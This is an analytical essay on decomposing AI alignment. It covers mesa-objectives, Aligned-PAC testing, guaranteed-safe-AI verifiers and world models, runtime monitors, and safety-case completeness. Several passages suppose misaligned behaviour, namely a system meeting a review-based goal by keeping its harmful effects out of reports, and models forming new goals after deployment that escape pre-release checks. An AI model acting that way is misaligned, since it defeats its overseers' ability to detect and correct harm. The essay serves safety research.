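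The table is also limited as a comparison because the routes have different top goals. The generalization-focused route looks better than the objective-focused route on several rows partly because its top goal is weaker.

The generalization-focused route is the best of the four as a guide to training a system that developers retrain often and whose mistakes they can reverse. Its parts concern behavior that developers can measure, and reducing failures helps even if some remain. It is no longer the best for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it generalizes badly, but none of the other three is then best on every row.

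### What could change the ranking

Some of the entries depend on how developers build AI. The objective-focused route covers only models that have mesa-objectives. If researchers learn to read those objectives reliably, developers could test inner alignment directly, and the route would do much better on its weakest row.

Demski associates this route with AI that pursues its own goals, as opposed to AI that only carries out tasks. However, a task-based system might still have a mesa-objective that concerns only the task at hand, such as "do what the user says". Inner alignment would then include making sure that the objective stays limited to the task.

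Wentworth's standard also assumes that AI is trained first and deployed afterward. If a model keeps learning from its users, they supply part of its training data, so no team inside the company fully controls that component. Work that was neatly divided before release may not stay that way.

The ranking also depends on what people want a decomposition for. A developer arguing that a particular system is safe needs completeness and plausible assumptions above all, and can tolerate overlapping parts. A research manager dividing work among teams should care more about whether the teams can work independently. Someone looking for ideas may do well with an incomplete list of desirable properties.

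A contributor to *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* distinguishes a list of dangers from a plan for avoiding them. A list of dangers should be judged mainly by whether it leaves any out, because a missing category could be fatal, while it doesn't matter much if one accident belongs in two categories. DeepMind's areas do better by this standard than the split into outer and inner misalignment, which doesn't clearly cover a criminal using a model that works exactly as its developers intended.

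People may even prefer a decomposition whose parts are harder than the original problem. One proposal splits alignment into building a system that can optimize any mathematically defined quantity and writing a mathematical definition of what people value. Its author suspects that the first part may be the harder one, but expects that many more computer scientists could work on it because it suits their existing methods. Turner objects to splitting alignment into outer and inner alignment because the split adds difficulty. Both could be right, since extra difficulty may be worth accepting if it attracts enough capable people, but not if no one can solve the new part.

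Developers could also follow both of Demski's routes for the same system. Demski thought that having the technology for both intent alignment and robustness would put people in a pretty good position, but that one route might be enough. If each route prevents catastrophe in at least 75% of cases, the chance that both fail is at most about 6% if their failures are independent, but could be as high as 25% if they aren't. Independence is unlikely because both routes rely on a reward that favors good behavior in training. If that reward is wrong, both can fail.

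## Can any decomposition be proved complete?

Some decompositions are easy to prove complete because their parts restate the goal, or because someone has assumed, as a domain property, that the goal holds whenever the parts do. A more informative proof needs a goal precise enough to be true or false of any given history, equally precise subgoals that don't just restate the goal, and true domain properties.

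### A formal stand-in for the goal

Kosoy's review of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* suggests that the standard definitions aren't precise enough for such a proof. She found them confusing. For example, she couldn't see how the "objective" in "mesa-objective" differs from a behavioral objective. She wanted mathematical notation to make the concepts precise, at least in a very simple toy model. The invented software company with its three policies is a model of this kind.

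Kosoy didn't ask for a formal version of impact alignment, the top goal, because that is the problem researchers are trying to solve. But a formal proof needs a formal conclusion, so researchers would have to replace "people would judge it bad" with something precise, such as "at least 4 of 12 reviewers reject the action after reading a report on it". They could then prove that a system never takes such an action. The goal would still be inadequate, because a system could meet it by keeping its harmful effects out of the reports.

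The same difficulty affects single words. *Superintelligence Safety* recommends stating requirements in formal logic to avoid ambiguity, but notes that someone still has to specify which real objects a symbol for "paperclip" refers to. A system could exploit any imprecision in that specification.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid writing a single formula for what people want. Their example is a self-driving car, which should drive safely and comfortably. Developers might train it to imitate human drivers, but a car with a good average imitation score can still have a dangerous fault. In the following invented case, hazards make up 0.1% of driving, and lower losses are better.

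| | Loss in ordinary driving | Loss in hazards | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.1008 |
| Model B | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.1100 |

Model A has the better average because it predicts ordinary driving slightly better, although it is terrible in hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would replace the average with separate requirements. Each requirement, which they call a proxy, consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ that the average loss must not exceed. If the thresholds are 0.12 for ordinary driving and 0.20 for hazards, model B meets both requirements, while model A fails the second and can't make up for it by imitating ordinary driving even better.

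A real task may have far more requirements than anyone can train on, so the framework assumes a probability distribution T over all of them. The aim is to find a model h that minimizes the probability of violating a requirement drawn from T:

P<sub>(ℓ, D, τ) ~ T</sub>( E<sub>x ~ D</sub>[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ).

They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a model trained on a sample will do on new examples. The new question is whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the model has never encountered.

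To measure this, let R be the average squared amount by which a model exceeds its thresholds, counting zero for every requirement it meets. The misalignment gap is R over all of T minus R over the training requirements. Alignment requires both a small gap and a small R over the training requirements, since a model that misses every requirement by the same amount has a gap of zero.

One of their theorems describes a test for a finished model. The tester draws n requirements independently from T, tries the model on k new examples for each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose that all losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the tester uses

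k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε,

both rounded up. If a model misses more than a share ε of all requirements by more than γ, it passes with probability at most δ.

With ε = 1%, γ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the test needs 600 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 21,000 examples in total. If a model badly misses just over 1% of the requirements and the tester draws one of these, 35 examples reveal the problem at least half the time. Each draw therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem, and the chance that all 600 draws miss it is at most 0.995<sup>600</sup>, or about 4.9%.

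The theorem applies to any model, whatever its internal workings, but its guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Suppose one requirement allows collisions in 0.1% of hazardous situations. With γ = 0.1, a car that collides in 10% of them doesn't count as violating it. Reducing γ to 0.001 would take 346,574 examples per requirement, or about 208 million in total. The 5% is also the chance that a given bad model passes, which is different from the chance that a model that has passed is bad. A developer who tests 1,000 bad models should expect up to 50 of them to pass. If developers use the results to change the model, they need new requirements for the next test.

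This proof is about T, which may not represent what people want. If 99.5% of the requirements in T concern politeness, a model can fail every safety requirement and still violate only 0.5% of the total. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that the agent and the model might overlook the same things. In the invented hospital, an agent could write 10,000 requirements about drug doses without considering that new equipment might use a different unit. The model could then meet every requirement in T and still give a patient ten times the right dose.

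They also leave open how many requirements a model must be trained on to do well on the rest. Their theorem about training covers only the requirements used in training. It assumes that some available model meets nearly all the requirements in T by a margin, which is a demanding form of the consistency condition. It also assumes that training reliably finds a good model however the requirements are weighted. The method repeatedly trains new models, giving more weight to requirements that earlier models missed, then picks one of these models at random for each use. The proof covers the average over these models, so any one of them may still violate a requirement.

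### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose checking an AI system against a mathematical description of its surroundings. Their formal definition has four parts:

- A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, given everything the system has observed and done so far.
- A world model m gives, for each state of the world and each action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next.
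- A safety specification ψ gives each combination of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- A verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m).

The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result is in a permitted range, such as 0.9999 or higher. The world model must also cover every future effect of the system that matters to the safety specification.

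These parts correspond closely to Zave and Jackson's relation between machine and world. The comparison below is new, but its example, an AI system that translates C programs into Rust, comes from Dalrymple and colleagues.

| Zave and Jackson | Guaranteed safe AI | Translating a program |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of the machine | Policy, or a single output | The translated program |
| Assumptions and domain properties | World model | The inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do |
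| Requirements | Safety specification | Both programs do the same thing, and the new one has none of the listed kinds of security flaw |
| Entailment | Verifier's proof | A proof that a computer can check |

If the system acts only on outputs that the verifier has proved safe, the entailment holds by construction. Nobody has to find out what the AI wants or how it generalizes, so this decomposition avoids the problems with mesa-objectives. However, the world model may be false or the safety specification inadequate.

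The world model doesn't have to be exact. The proof covers every course of events the model allows, so it holds as long as the real one is among them. For example, a model that allows any machine temperature below 50 degrees can support a valid guarantee without predicting the temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

A false world model can make a correct proof worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited physical properties of hardware to break into systems whose software had been formally proved correct. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) examines a similar problem by giving Claude Opus 5.5 a faulty model of a game's rules and a valid proof that winning was impossible under those rules. The real game might still be winnable. A list of the rules that the proof relied on helped Claude find the mistakes.

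Developers can allow for some error in the world model. If the model has at most a probability e of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With e = 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Even a perfect proof then gives little assurance over a long period, and someone still has to justify the 0.1% figure.

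The verifier can also be faulty. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe. For instance, the verifier must accept only valid proofs, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. The first condition is a claim about a program, so it needs its own proof or other evidence.

Logic also limits which systems can be proved safe. A single bad step disproves the claim that nothing bad will ever happen, and no number of good steps can establish it, but a proof can cover every step at once. However, for any given formal theory, some safe programs have no safety proof in it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviors above a certain level of complexity. These results rule out a single method that recognizes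 every safe system. The results don't stop developers from choosing a design they can prove safe, though developers may have to reject other safe designs.

### Does the world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem to the world model, because developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

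Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but the verification did not cover the electronics or the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Removing the software risk entirely would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

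Dickson expects the most serious AI threats to be much harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was close to the limit of what researchers could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on someone would require simulating all of them for years.

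*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a coauthor of the 2024 paper, argues that a guarantee doesn't need such precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

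The reply shows how caution can make a problem manageable, but it also changes the goal. Dickson had asked whether a DNA sequence could cause harm, and mentioned that someone might insert a sequence into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A sequence inserted this way doesn't have to enter a cell by itself, so it could pass the surface test and still do harm. As a refinement of "this sequence is harmless", the test covers only sequences that enter cells by themselves.

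A cautious world model can also make a guarantee useless. If the model allows pedestrians to step into the road at any moment and at any distance from a car, the only way to guarantee that the car never drives into anyone is to keep it parked. Developers can narrow the behavior that the model allows, but then they have to show that real pedestrians stay within those limits.

The reply also recommends a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. The proof for the main AI system then only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps. This makes short-term guarantees much more useful, provided the monitor detects the difference in time and the backup can recover.

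The reply also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to the complaint that the approach merely moves the problem, because critics can examine a written assumption, though writing it down doesn't make it true. The reply accepts that the method suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots, and doesn't claim that the method solves alignment in general.

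Recent work has shifted in the same direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with Dalrymple, who was then directing a program on guaranteed safety at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop AI that could use the program's mathematical tools, but canceled this because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. It is much easier to prove things about a firewall than about a human body, since a firewall's inputs are digital messages and it has to let some through and block others.

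By May 2026, the program had moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers. She expects AI agents to produce proofs on a very large scale, leaving people mainly to check the specifications and assumptions behind them. Hatfield-Dodds had also identified these as a weak point, and the program is developing tools to help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions in them.

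### Goals that appear after deployment

A proof about a system's goals may also stop applying if the system adopts new ones. *Superintelligence Safety* argues that requirements engineering has no theory for this. Zave and Jackson's relation concerns what people require of a machine. Later versions added preferences and optional goals, and one covers adaptive systems, which switch between prepared configurations when they detect that they aren't meeting a requirement. All the goals in these theories belong to people. Another method, Tropos, gives goals to software agents, but engineers assign them during design. *Superintelligence Safety* proposes extending the theory to systems that set their own goals at run time, but doesn't work out the extension.

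The gap is more serious for some decompositions than for others. If a verifier checks every output before it takes effect, the proof doesn't depend on which goal produced the output, so it still holds when the model forms a new goal. Demski's objective-focused route lacks this protection, because checking the mesa-objective before release doesn't cover goals that the model forms afterward.

The obvious repair is to add a subgoal requiring that whenever the system replaces an aligned goal, the new goal is also aligned. Like Demski's argument that alignment is transitive, this repair works only if "aligned" is an exact condition.

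If each new goal only has to be similar to the last, small differences can add up. Even if every goal has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before it, the latest goal's correlation with the original can fall to about 0.01 after 11 changes and below zero after 12. Developers would therefore also have to compare each new goal with the original, which nobody can yet do reliably for goals inside a large model.

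### Safety cases and the risks nobody listed

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can still make a structured argument, called a safety case, that it is safe enough for a particular use. They start from a claim such as "the chance of severe harm is below 1 in 10,000", split it into smaller claims, and support those with evidence. A safety case is structured like a goal tree, so it can be incomplete in the same way. If developers rule out four ways a model could cause harm, they still have to show that there are no others.

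*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) deals with this by adding "completeness claims", which mark each step that assumes the developers have identified all the relevant cases. It also provides a checklist of defeaters, reasons the argument might fail, for a safety case about AI misuse in cyberattacks. Among other things, developers should admit that some risks are unpredictable and check that key terms keep the same meaning throughout. One suggestion is to include at least one threat that nobody has discussed in the literature.

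The checklist also covers whether the assumptions in different safety cases are compatible, which is a form of the consistency test. For example, a hypothetical company's misuse case might depend on investigators being able to read a year of customer conversations, while its privacy case depends on the company deleting them after a day. Each argument may work separately, but the company can't rely on both.

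*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case and lists its defeaters in a table. Some remain open. One of these concerns the top claim, because the case sets a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving that number or assessing how confident anyone should be in it. The paper cautions that an open defeater isn't evidence that the case will fail. Many of the defeaters would defeat an argument that relied only on the model being incapable of harm, but they matter less here because the case depends heavily on controls and other safeguards.

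A completeness claim tells critics where to look, but a little doubt about it can outweigh all the other evidence. Suppose that developers have shown that the listed risks add up to no more than 1 in 10,000, and that they are 99% sure the list is complete. If they know nothing about a risk they may have missed, they have to allow for the possibility that it would certainly cause harm. The highest total risk is then

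0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%,

which is about 100 times the target. Reducing the listed risks to zero would hardly change this figure.

Safeguards that don't depend on the list help much more. If monitoring and backups would stop 99% of the harm from risks that nobody thought of, the total falls to about 2 in 10,000. But the developers need evidence for that 99%, and they can't test a safeguard directly against a danger they haven't imagined.
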